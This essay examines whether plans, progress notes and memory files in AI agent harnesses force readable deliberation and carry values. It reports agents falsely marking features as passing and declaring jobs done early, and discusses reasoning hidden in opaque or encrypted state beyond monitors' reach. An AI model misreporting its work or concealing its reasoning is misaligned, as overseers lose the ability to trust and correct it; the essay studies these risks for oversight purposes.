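# Written plans, notes and memory in AI agents: do they force explicit deliberation, and do they carry values?

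## What do agent harnesses make a model write down?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Agents now write software, search the web and operate business systems for hours or days, producing working documents such as to-do lists, plans, progress notes and memory files. Engineers introduced these documents to keep long jobs on course. Some people also see a safety benefit, because an agent that has to write down its intentions may have to reason in words, where people can read the reasoning and the agent's stated principles can affect what it does.

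### The loop and the harness

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are chunks about the length of a short word. It can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. The model keeps no record of its own between calls, so any information it needs about earlier work has to be in the text it receives.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead. Each round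 lengthens the prompt, and a single user request can set off hundreds of rounds, enough to exhaust the context window.

The program that does all this is the harness, or scaffold. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) say it includes the control loop, tools, reading and writing memory, and error recovery. They also warn against confusing the length of a task with the size of a context window or with memory. A model can work through a task of many steps with a small window if the harness keeps summarising, but even a huge window provides no long-term memory if every session starts blank.

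An invented case will make the rest easier to follow. A firm asks an agent to move its billing system to new software. The job takes 600 steps, more than one context window can hold, and comes with one restriction: "ask before touching customer records". At step 212 the agent's plan file contains these lines:

```
1. Map old invoice fields to new ones      done
2. Copy invoices, check totals             done
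3. Import payment history                  in progress
4. Move customer records (ask first)       to do
5. Switch live billing to new system       to do
```

As the session closes, the agent adds a progress note:

```
Session 4, steps 161-212. Copied 48,210 invoices, totals match.
Payment import stops on 37 duplicate customer entries.
Next: clear the duplicates, rerun the import, start item 4.
```

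Almost all of this note describes work. The restriction is now only two words beside item 4. Those words don't appear under item 3, which includes a proposal to clear duplicate customer entries. An agent that continues the job from this note has to infer that clearing duplicates means changing customer records.

### Chain of thought and external state

Plans and notes are external state, meaning text that an agent stores outside its context window and can read again later. Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes just before it answers or acts. Harnesses usually discard it, though Codex, as Bolin explains, passes earlier reasoning back to the model in encrypted form for as long as the conversation lasts. People have used the word "scratchpad" for both. Researchers in 2021 used it for intermediate steps of the chain-of-thought kind, while Engineering Playbook's *TodoWrite and Task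 Management* calls the to-do list in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a "visible scratchpad".

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the intermediate steps of long additions and of computer programs before giving a result, and the models then got more of them right. A year later, Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates written thoughts with actions and their results. This extended written reasoning to decisions about what to do next. In both cases, the text stayed inside the context window. Two 2023 papers stored text outside it. *Generative Agents*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, gave each of 25 simulated townspeople a running record of observations in plain English. Whenever a character had to act, the program retrieved entries based on how recent, important and relevant they were. *MemGPT*, by Charles Packer and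 colleagues, treated the context window like a computer's working memory and let the model call functions to move text to outside storage and back.

### The kinds of external state

Present-day harnesses use several sorts of document, which differ in who writes them, who reads them and how long they last.

The to-do list is the shortest-lived. Engineering Playbook places it in the state of the conversation and notes that it resets when the session ends, so it barely counts as external. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude keeps such a list for most work of three or more distinct actions. It adds each task when it identifies it, marks it as in progress when it starts, and marks it as completed when it succeeds. The list is for users as well as the model, since an older guide, Anthropic's *Todo Lists*, gives keeping users informed as one of its purposes. Codex has a comparable planning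 tool. In Bolin's listing, the tool has a required field for the plan and an optional one for an explanation, so a model can list its steps without giving reasons.

Plan files last longer, and an agent usually writes one before the work begins. Anthropic built a harness in which one agent, the planner, expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Given a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, the planner specified 16 features spread over ten rounds of work. A second agent built the features and a third tested them. The engineer told the planner to avoid detailed technical instructions, because an error in them would spread into everything built on them. Before each round, the builder and the tester exchanged files to agree on what would count as finished. One round had 27 test criteria.

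An agent adds to a progress log as it works or at the end of a session, and reads it first in the next session. *Harness engineering guide*, a collection of engineering notes, includes the simplest version, a technique called Ralph. A one-line loop repeatedly gives the same prompt to a fresh agent, and only the work and notes that agents save in files accumulate. Agents also keep logs outside programming. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that Claude, playing a Pokémon game, kept tallies across thousands of steps, such as how many levels a creature had gained towards a target, and drew maps without being told how to organise its notes. After a context reset, when the harness starts a new session with only notes and files to go on, Claude read its notes and continued the same training or exploration.

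A feature list describes what the finished product must do. An agent writes it at the start, and the agent in each later session uses it to choose what to work on next.

Memory files can hold almost anything. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives Claude a directory where it can create, view, edit, rename and delete files. When a developer turns the tool on, the system adds an instruction for Claude to check the directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" there. The instruction includes a warning that Claude's context window might be reset at any moment. It is unusually open-ended about what to record, though a developer can narrow it to a single topic.

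Claude Code keeps two sorts of memory apart, as Anthropic's documentation explains. People write a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for a project, and Claude reads it at the start of every session. Claude writes "auto memory" for itself, in four categories:

- the user's role, expertise and preferences
- corrections the user has given and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions
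- where to find information outside the project

Claude leaves out of its notes anything it could recover from the code. At the start of a session, the harness loads at most 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to these notes, whichever limit comes first, and Claude opens the detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic says that both kinds of memory are context and do not enforce anything. To rule out an action, a developer has to use a separate mechanism that blocks it whatever the model decides.

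People can read these notes as well. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log on its hosted agent service that links each memory to the agent and session it came from, and lets developers restore earlier versions. Memories can also be written after a job. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026) presents a feature called "dreaming", which goes through past transcripts in batches and turns them into structured memory.

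Compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary so that the session can continue, is a borderline case because the summary goes straight back into the context window. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the model summarises the message history, keeping design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Codex used to do much the same. It now calls a service that returns several items, including an encrypted one that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". This description doesn't establish whether the encrypted item contains sentences. Either way, users and developers can't read it, so a harness can carry an agent's state forward without producing a document that outsiders can inspect.

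### Anthropic's coding harness of November 2025

Justin Young's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) shows several of these documents used together. The test task was to build a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, from a short request. Young compares an agent working across sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. When Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, ran in a plain loop with compaction, it did not produce a web application of professional quality. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much already worked, and declare the job done.

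Anthropic's remedy was to give the first session a different prompt from later sessions. It calls the first session the "initializer agent" and the later ones the "coding agent", but both used the same tools, system prompt and rest of the harness. The initializer wrote a set of files, each of which addressed a particular failure.

| Failure | What the first session writes | What later sessions do with it |
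|---|---|---|
| Declaring the whole project finished too early | A list of features | Read it at the start and choose one unfinished feature |
| Leaving bugs or undocumented work behind | A progress file, and a history of code changes in the program git | Read both and run a basic test at the start; update both at the end |
| Marking a feature complete without proper testing | The same list of features | Test the feature as a user would before changing its mark |
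| Spending time working out how to run the application | A setup script, init.sh | Read the script at the start and use it to launch the application |

The feature list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries. Each had a category, a one-line description, steps for testing the feature and a field recording whether it passed, initially set to "false". Young's team stored the list in JSON, a strict format for structured data, after finding that the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, which is lightly formatted plain text. The prompt allowed later sessions to change only the pass field and included a strongly worded warning that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. A session that had broken something could also use Git to return to an earlier working version.

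Even with these files, Claude marked features as passing that did not work end to end, until the engineers gave it a browser tool and told it to test as a human user would. It still could not see certain pop-up windows, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), an outside review, points out that Anthropic published no completion rates, bug counts or comparisons with a baseline. The post is good evidence of what engineers make a model write and why, but weaker evidence of how much each file helped. Anthropic has since removed parts of its harnesses as newer models needed them less.

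The feature list doesn't require the model to write down why a feature matters or which should take priority if two conflict. People wrote the rules of conduct, such as the ban on deleting tests, in the prompts.

### From written state to values

The safety argument built on practices like these has three steps:

1. Long tasks force an agent's state into text.
2. Text that guides action amounts to deliberation.
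3. Deliberation lets the values an agent endorses govern what it does.

Explicit deliberation is weighing options and reasons in language before acting, in a way that affects the action. A justification written after the decision doesn't count, because it has no effect on what the agent does. Following a checklist need not count either, since the text affects the agent's actions but the agent may not weigh anything. In the billing case, the agent would be deliberating if it weighed in writing the day saved by merging the 37 duplicates now against the firm's wish to be asked, and used the result to decide whether to merge them.

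Task bookkeeping means records of what needs to be done, what has been done and what the agent has found. The progress note in the billing case contains only bookkeeping.

Values are the standing priorities that decide what an agent does when its task leaves a choice open or its aims conflict. "Ask before touching customer records" is an instruction for one job, and an agent could follow it exactly with no regard for the customers. Its values would show in cases the instruction doesn't clearly cover, such as whether a test copy of the records counts, or what to do if nobody at the firm answers for six hours and the deadline is that evening. The values an agent endorses are the ones it affirms when asked about such cases in general terms. They may or may not be the ones that decide what it does hundreds of steps into a task.

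Each step can fail separately. State may leave the context window in a form that nobody can read, as with the encrypted item in Codex. An agent may follow a text without weighing any options as it goes, whether they were weighed beforehand or never. And an agent may deliberate at length about the duplicates purely as a question of database design, without considering the firm's wish to be asked.

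## Why do long tasks push an agent's state into text?

The claim that long tasks force an agent's state into text rests on three separate facts about language models. A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning before it has to write something, which mainly explains chain of thought. It uses what it has read less effectively as its context window fills, which mainly explains to-do lists. Once the window is full, the agent has to continue in a new one that contains only what the harness puts there, which explains handoff notes and memory files.

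### The limit on unwritten reasoning

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes the results up to the next layer. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. A layer can use what the layers below it computed, for this token and for earlier ones, but it can't send its own results back down. Only the finished token returns to the bottom of the stack, as part of the input for the next pass.

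Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue from this that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. Steps are dependent, or serial, when each needs the result of the one before. In the billing case, a model can compare 37 pairs of customer entries at the same time, but tracing a payment through a string of corrected invoices is serial, because each invoice gives the number of the next. With enough invoices, the model can't reach the last one in a single pass and has to use its written tokens as working memory.

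Korbak and colleagues argue that transformers must use chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that by default people can understand what it contains. They call this combination the "externalized reasoning property". Only the need for working memory comes from the architecture. People can understand the text because models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their human senses. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, and Korbak and colleagues also allow that a readable chain of thought might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

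Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. Models also write out plenty of reasoning that they could have done silently, which helps people who monitor them. This habit is less dependable than necessity because a developer may remove it, for instance by penalising long answers in training. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour seen so far in models' reasoning was written out from necessity and how much from propensity. The same doubt applies to an agent's files. Seeing that payments should go in before live billing switches over takes very little serial reasoning, so an agent that writes this order in a plan file is probably following a habit or an instruction.

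Fabien Roger made an earlier version of the argument in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023). He proposed that the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks would have language models at their core, that a model could not find an effective plan to defeat humanity in one forward pass, and that models would solve complex tasks using English text. He gave these hypotheses about a 20% chance of being true if such systems arrived before 2030.

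Roger based his argument partly on counting serial steps. One pass through a model allows about as many steps as the model has layers, a number he expected to stay below 2,000. Writing multiplies that by the number of tokens written, so even if only one token in ten is useful, 4,000 tokens allow 400 times as many steps. For comparison, he estimated that a person takes more than 100,000 steps to think up a complex deception, since a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire and the thinking takes minutes. He said he could be wrong if new architectures allow more internal steps, if training produces a private language more efficient than English, or if a few thousand steps turn out to be enough.

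Counting layers is a rough measure, because designers can group the same arithmetic into more or fewer of them. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses a measure from the theory of computation, which treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, each combining two numbers or transforming one. The depth of a computation is the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of limited size that gives the same outputs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of such a path that does not pass through anything people can interpret, such as a written token.

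They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units and gives out one number:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which makes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies four inputs at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
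- The output multiplies four inputs at once and adds them in pairs, which makes 3.

The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If people could read the values that leave the second layer, the opaque depth would drop to 6, because the longest unreadable stretch would then run from the input to that point.

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the same method gives an upper bound of 11,662 steps at the model's maximum context length. Doubling that length adds only 20 steps, so a larger context window hardly increases how long a model can reason without writing. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, its chain of reasoning could run to nearly 11.7 million steps, with at most 11,662 between one readable token and the next.

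These results depend on what counts as readable. *DiffusionGemma* is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and then refines them. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate states count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore proposed a test people can apply before training a model. Under this test, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else.

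Under this test, an agent that compacts its context into a text summary, or stores memories as text, has the opaque depth of a single forward pass however long it runs. An agent that stores and rereads unreadable memories gains depth each time it does so, which can remove its need to write readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the model's size sets no upper limit on depth in this case. But Sheffield and colleagues still count a chain of thought as readable if training has gradually garbled it, so a low opaque depth shows that a model has to write, but not that anyone can follow what it writes.

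The depth limit also doesn't require an agent to save anything, so a harness can discard a chain of thought as soon as the model has acted on it. The limit matters for files only when the agent needs the result of long reasoning after the original text is gone. The agent must then either have stored the result or work it out again. The text doesn't have to contain sentences of reasoning either, since code and structured data count under the test. For example, an agent that looks up an invoice, reads the number of the next one and looks that up is doing its serial work through tool requests and their results.

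### Attention in a filling window

An agent may lose track of its task well before its context window is full. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information as its context grows, and suggests two causes. A transformer relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length, from 400 million at 20,000 tokens to 40 billion at 200,000. Models also see more short texts than long ones in training. The decline is gradual. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes the hard limit of the context window from an "effective context window", the often much shorter length beyond which a model's reasoning is no longer good enough.

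Difficulty finding the relevant passage only partly explains why models do worse on long inputs. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve everything they needed, their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, well within the lengths they were supposed to handle. It also fell when the researchers put all the evidence immediately before the question. The researchers suggest having the model recite the evidence first and then solve the problem from the recitation, which turns a long task into a short one.

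*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading open models, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on searches for hard-to-find answers. In long searches, the models often gave up or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before the window was full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs this way on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Telling it to continue searching reduced the figure only to 57.8%. When the harness summarised the context each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the figure fell to 1.4% and correct answers rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, although many of the other runs then reached the limit of 100 turns without an answer. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed attempts in the context were generally more likely to end with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer it was unsure of,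 so length was not the only cause.

Some evidence points the other way. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine models artificial tasks such as keeping a ledger, and varied the number of steps and the amount of history separately. With each doubling of the steps, success fell faster when the models saw a shortened history than when they saw all of it. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline and that cutting the context worsens it. The models were mostly small or old, and these tasks had at most 32 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about context windows holding hundreds of thousands of tokens. It shows that an agent can perform worse when a harness removes the record of the agent's earlier work, which is an argument for choosing carefully what to keep.

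Newer models have largely overcome the simplest part of the problem, which is recalling a passage from a long text. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 100% on a recall test with eight target passages in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% at up to a million. The previous model scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Tracking things that change is harder. *LEAPS* (2026), which evaluated 30 models at lengths of up to 512,000 tokens, found that the models, including ones with similar results on recall tests, became worse at tracking states and learning patterns as the context grew. It covered Astra's predecessor but not Astra. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-5.4, which does well on a standard recall test but begins to decline at about 40,000 tokens on a harder one that requires tracking many items, as an agent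 must on step 212 of a billing migration.

### Recitation and the file system at Manus

A typical task for Manus, a general-purpose agent, takes about 50 tool calls, enough for the model to drift off topic or forget an early goal, according to *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025). On complex tasks, the agent therefore creates a file called todo.md and rewrites it as it goes, ticking off finished items. Each rewrite is a tool call that contains the list, and the harness adds it to the end of the context, so the model has just read its plan when it chooses its next action. Ji calls this recitation and describes it as a deliberate way of directing the model's attention.

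Ji gives no measurements of how well recitation works, and his explanation may be incomplete. He attributes the benefit to the list's position near the end of the context, but in the tests with perfect retrieval, position alone did not restore performance. It may matter as much that a to-do list condenses a long history into a few lines. Recitation also helps only with what is on the list. In the billing case, each rewrite would bring "ask first" to the end of the context beside item 4, while the firm's full instruction would stay at the top, farther away with every step.

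Cost affects how Manus writes. The model reads the whole context before every action and then usually produces only a short tool request, so Manus reads about 100 tokens for each one it writes. Providers charge less for text they have already processed and cached. When Ji wrote, a million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet cost $3 uncached and 30 cents cached, and Opper's price list *GPT-6 Astra* has the same tenfold gap, at $10 and $1. A change near the start of the context makes the cache unusable from that point on, so Ji advises against altering earlier actions and results. Recitation fits this advice because each rewrite adds a new copy of the list and leaves the old ones in place.

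Manus makes an exception for bulky material and uses its file system as memory. The agent can drop a web page's text from its context if it keeps the address, or a document's contents if it keeps the path. Ji insists that such compression be restorable, because nobody can predict which observation will matter ten steps later. The billing agent could safely drop the details of 48,210 copied invoices if it kept the location of the log. By the same rule, it could shorten the firm's instruction to "ask first" only if it also noted where to find the original.

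Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the context so that the model is less likely to repeat them. This advice is in tension with Xia and colleagues' finding that models give up more readily as failures accumulate. A short note of what failed and why might help the agent avoid repeating mistakes without keeping every failure in the context, though neither Ji nor Xia and colleagues tested this.

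### When the window runs out

A long enough job will overflow a model's context window, however well the model attends to what is in it. Suppose each step of the billing job adds 4,000 tokens, counting the request, the result and any reasoning that stays in the context. A window of 200,000 tokens then holds 50 steps, close to the 52 that the agent completed in session 4. The full 600-step job needs 12 windows and 11 handoffs, ignoring the space that instructions and notes take up. A handoff note of 2,000 tokens fills 1% of the new window and replaces 100 times its length in earlier context. If notes stay that short, the last one has to cover 2.2 million tokens of work, or 1,100 times its length.

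The window in this example is a little small by current standards. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the typical size for leading models at about 256,000 tokens or more, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a window of a million. At that size, the billing job would need three windows and two handoffs. Real jobs can be large too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem, though that total probably counts text again each time the model rereads it.

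Handoffs would be attractive even if the window had no limit, because they reduce this rereading. In a single window, the billing agent would read 4,000 tokens at the first step and 2.4 million at the last, or about 721 million over the whole task. In 12 windows, it would read about 61 million. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji quotes, with all the older text cached, the input would cost roughly $223 in one window and $25 in 12.

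The timing of a handoff or compaction also affects what survives. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* criticises harnesses that wait until the window is nearly full, because by then stale and mistaken material has influenced the model for many steps. It also criticises harnesses that compact at regular intervals, because they may interrupt a subtask and erase something the agent still needs. Compacting in the middle of the payment import, for example, could lose the list of 37 duplicates.

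### What has to be stored, and in what form

When its context window fills, an agent has to store something elsewhere to continue the job, but it doesn't have to store a note that people can read. Codex already carries an encrypted item from one stretch of a session to the next. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) describes another example, in which Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how models cope with unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves "opaque reasoning state" between requests and compacts long conversations. The result shows that an agent can work very well with stored state that outsiders can't read, but not how much that state contributed, because the harnesses differed in more than one way.

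An agent can also store text without writing a note. In Codex, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows, so it can find a requirement it never put in its notes. People could read such an archive, but it records everything that passed through the context and need not include any statement of what the agent intends.

The pressures on the billing agent therefore differ in strength:

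| What the agent writes or stores | What makes it do so | Could it manage otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results of a long chain of dependent steps | The architecture | Not with a standard transformer, though tool requests can hold the results |
| Some record of steps 1 to 212 | The size of the window | No, but the record could be encrypted or a raw log |
| A to-do list that it keeps rewriting | Better results | Yes, with more risk of losing track |
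| A progress note in plain English | Instructions and training | Yes, if the harness stored the same information in another form |
| Its reasons for waiting before it merges customer records | None of these directly | Yes, by waiting without recording why |

The categories can overlap. A developer may add an instruction because it improves results, and training may then turn it into a habit. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, improves its work by using its own notes, which gives developers a reason to keep asking for them. But note-taking can disappear if it stops improving results, or if something people can't read works better.

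None of the three pressures requires an agent to state its reasons. A chain of dependent steps can consist of invoice numbers, a recited plan can be a checklist, and a handoff note can give the next action with no explanation. Recording some reasons does help an agent get good results. OpenAI complains that repeated compaction can lose the details of why a fix failed, and an agent without those details may try the same fix again. A note saying "duplicates left alone, waiting for the firm's permission" would help in much the same way, because a new session that finds 37 unmerged duplicates and no explanation may well merge them. But a repeated bad fix fails its next test, whereas merging the records without permission gets the import running. So unless somebody checks for permission, the need to finish the job gives an agent a reason to write the note about the failed fix but not the one about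 the firm's wishes.

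## Do written plans and notes change what an agent does?

Even a complete, accurate note does nothing for the billing job if the agent ignores it in the next session. Researchers have looked for an effect by comparing agents with and without a written record, and by checking whether agents carry out the plans they write. A record can multiply how much of a long job an agent finishes, but agents often depart from their own plans within a few steps.

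### Removing the files

The largest effect comes from a long, repetitive job. In *InfiAgent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that keeps the lasting record of a task in files. Before each step, it creates a fresh context from a snapshot of the agent's files and its last ten or so actions, so the context stays about the same size however long the job runs. They asked agents to write a short summary and a relevance score for each of 80 academic papers. They measured coverage, the number of papers for which the agent's summary made at least one statement about the content, beyond the title and publication details. Then they removed the files and had the harness compress the growing history instead.

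| Model | Average coverage with files (range) | Average coverage without files (range) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 (15 to 80) | 3.2 (1 to 7) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 (80 in every run) | 21.1 (20 to 25) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 (80 in every run) | 27.7 (11 to 77) |

In its best run without files, Sonnet covered 77 papers, so it could do the work, but not reliably. Claude Code with the same model averaged 29.1. Yu and colleagues inspected the ordinary agents' failures and found that the agents often stopped early, skipped papers or wrote summaries that mostly restated titles.

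This comes close to isolating the effect of written state, because the models and the task stayed the same. But the experiment compared files with a compressed history, so it doesn't show how they compare with a complete history in a large enough context window. Rebuilding the context at every step may also account for some of the gain. Coverage doesn't measure how good the summaries were, and a list of 80 similar items suits task bookkeeping unusually well. The agent has to know which paper comes next but rarely has to choose between courses of action.

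### Records with checks and reminders

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides each job among three roles, normally all played by the same model. A manager keeps the task state, which lists requirements, outputs and facts and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager has no access to the computer, so it assigns one subtask at a time to an executor, which starts with a fresh context and does the work. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the result. The manager marks a requirement as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it, and the harness discards the executor's history. In the billing case, "totals match" would enter the record only after the auditor had compared the totals.

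On WeaveBench, whose tasks mix desktop programs with typed commands, Claude Code running Qwen 3.7-Plus passed 59 of 114 tasks by itself and 92 with the three-role harness around it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the harness raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.2%. On OSWorld 2.0, whose desktop tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, the model completed 9 of 108 tasks with the harness, compared with 3 in the benchmark's official results, which used a different way of operating the computer. The harness used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

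In one task, the ordinary agent noticed that a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, had stopped responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. Under the new harness, the task state recorded the failed attempt and the evidence that was still missing, and later executors collected it. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The record probably helped, but the agent also had fresh contexts and an auditor, and Ma and colleagues did not test these parts separately.

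*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared LongHorizon-Harness with an agent that kept its full history. Across four benchmarks and three models, the harness did better in nine of the twelve comparisons and worse in three. Two of the three losses were on diagnosis tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the harness suits work with outputs an auditor can verify, whereas progress in a diagnosis consists of uncertain inferences.

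Their own harness has the agent act on an explicit belief state, a written account of the current situation, instead of its history. The account lists the relevant objects, their condition and the relations between them. It also lists what the agent still has to find out, such as why 37 customer entries are duplicated, and what it still has to bring about, such as a finished payment import. After each action, the agent revises the account and a checker looks for contradictions and unsupported claims. If the agent stops making progress, the harness adds constraints to get it moving again.

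This harness scored highest in all twelve combinations of benchmark and model. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, it raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, from 62.7% with full history to 88.8%. On RCA-100, where the agent must find the causes of software failures, it raised success from 24.3% to 38.8% but used five times as many tokens.

Much of the gain depended on the checks. The ALFWorld score fell to 73.9% without the consistency checker and to 73.1% without the response to stalled progress. On LOCA-Bench, which tests agents in settings with increasingly long descriptions, two of the three models did slightly worse with an unchecked belief state than with their full history. An agent that relies on its own description of the situation will also act on the mistakes in it. Luo and colleagues didn't test a variant with the belief state alone, so we can't tell from the experiment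 how much of the gain comes from writing.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses "behavioral state decay", in which an agent has seen a requirement or a failed attempt, and may still have it in its context, but no longer acts on it. To counter this, the paper adds a second model that monitors the agent. At every step, the second model updates a bank of notes on facts and past attempts, then either inserts a short reminder into the agent's next prompt or adds nothing.

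Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6% to 45.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the helper. Its score on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Opus was the stronger model, so Sonnet may have gained from Opus's judgement as well as from the notes. When Opus helped another copy of Opus, the gains were about 2.5 points, or two more tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench.

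Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the system on τ²-Bench, with Sonnet as the working agent:

| What Sonnet received | Tasks passed, out of 278 |
|---|---|
| No help | 153 |
| The whole bank of notes at every step | 163 |
| Reminders from a helper that kept no notes | 169 |
| Reminders from a helper that kept notes and could stay silent | 170 |

So almost all the improvement was possible without a lasting record. The helper without notes saw only the task and recent messages, but that was usually enough to write a useful reminder. Results differed across the three businesses. Sonnet completed 39 of 50 airline tasks with the helper that kept notes, 34 with no help and 31 with the helper without notes. On telecom tasks, the helper without notes did better than the one with notes by ten tasks. Each task was run as a single conversation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

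The airline cases are the closest in this group to the instruction "ask before touching customer records". In one, a customer claimed Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Sonnet on its own paid compensation based on the claim. With the helper, it received a reminder to rely on the verified record. In another case, a reminder of the airline's rules stopped Sonnet from changing a ticket that did not allow changes. Wu and colleagues found that successful reminders often came just before an action that would change something. The billing agent likewise needs to see the firm's restriction when it is about to merge the duplicates.

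### When notes make an agent worse

Notes can also do harm, even when they come from correct information. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that draw general lessons from their experience and rewrite them as they go. They began with 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. Each puzzle requires working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. They gave the model the correct solutions to the same puzzles one at a time, had it update its lessons after each, and tested it again.

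The model's accuracy fell to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show about 46%.) When the model instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. Both cases used the same solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

Some decline was likely in any case, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve the first time. They therefore ran a larger test of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. The choice of puzzles can't explain the fall between the first round and the tenth.

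Stronger agents in full control of their own memory also improved and then declined. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still better than without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%.

Zhang's *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a shorter web version of the work, shows how lessons can lose detail. One task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. In the first round, the lesson included "max size" as an example of what to compute. After 50 rounds, the lesson was to find the maximum of some numeric attribute, with no mention of size. Other lessons lost the conditions under which they applied. One, from a set of simulated science experiments, was to use a lighter or an oven to change a substance's state, although many of those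 tasks required cooling.

Original records helped agents more than lessons drawn from them. Zhang and colleagues let some agents choose whether to keep a past puzzle with its solution, delete it, or turn it into a lesson. These agents mostly kept the originals and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons. Agents that could only keep or delete did as well as those with all three options. When an agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory, but reading only the stored puzzles gave it nearly the whole benefit. This supports Manus's advice to compress only what the agent can restore.

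These failures are also good evidence that notes influence behaviour. A model that ignored its lessons would have kept its original score.

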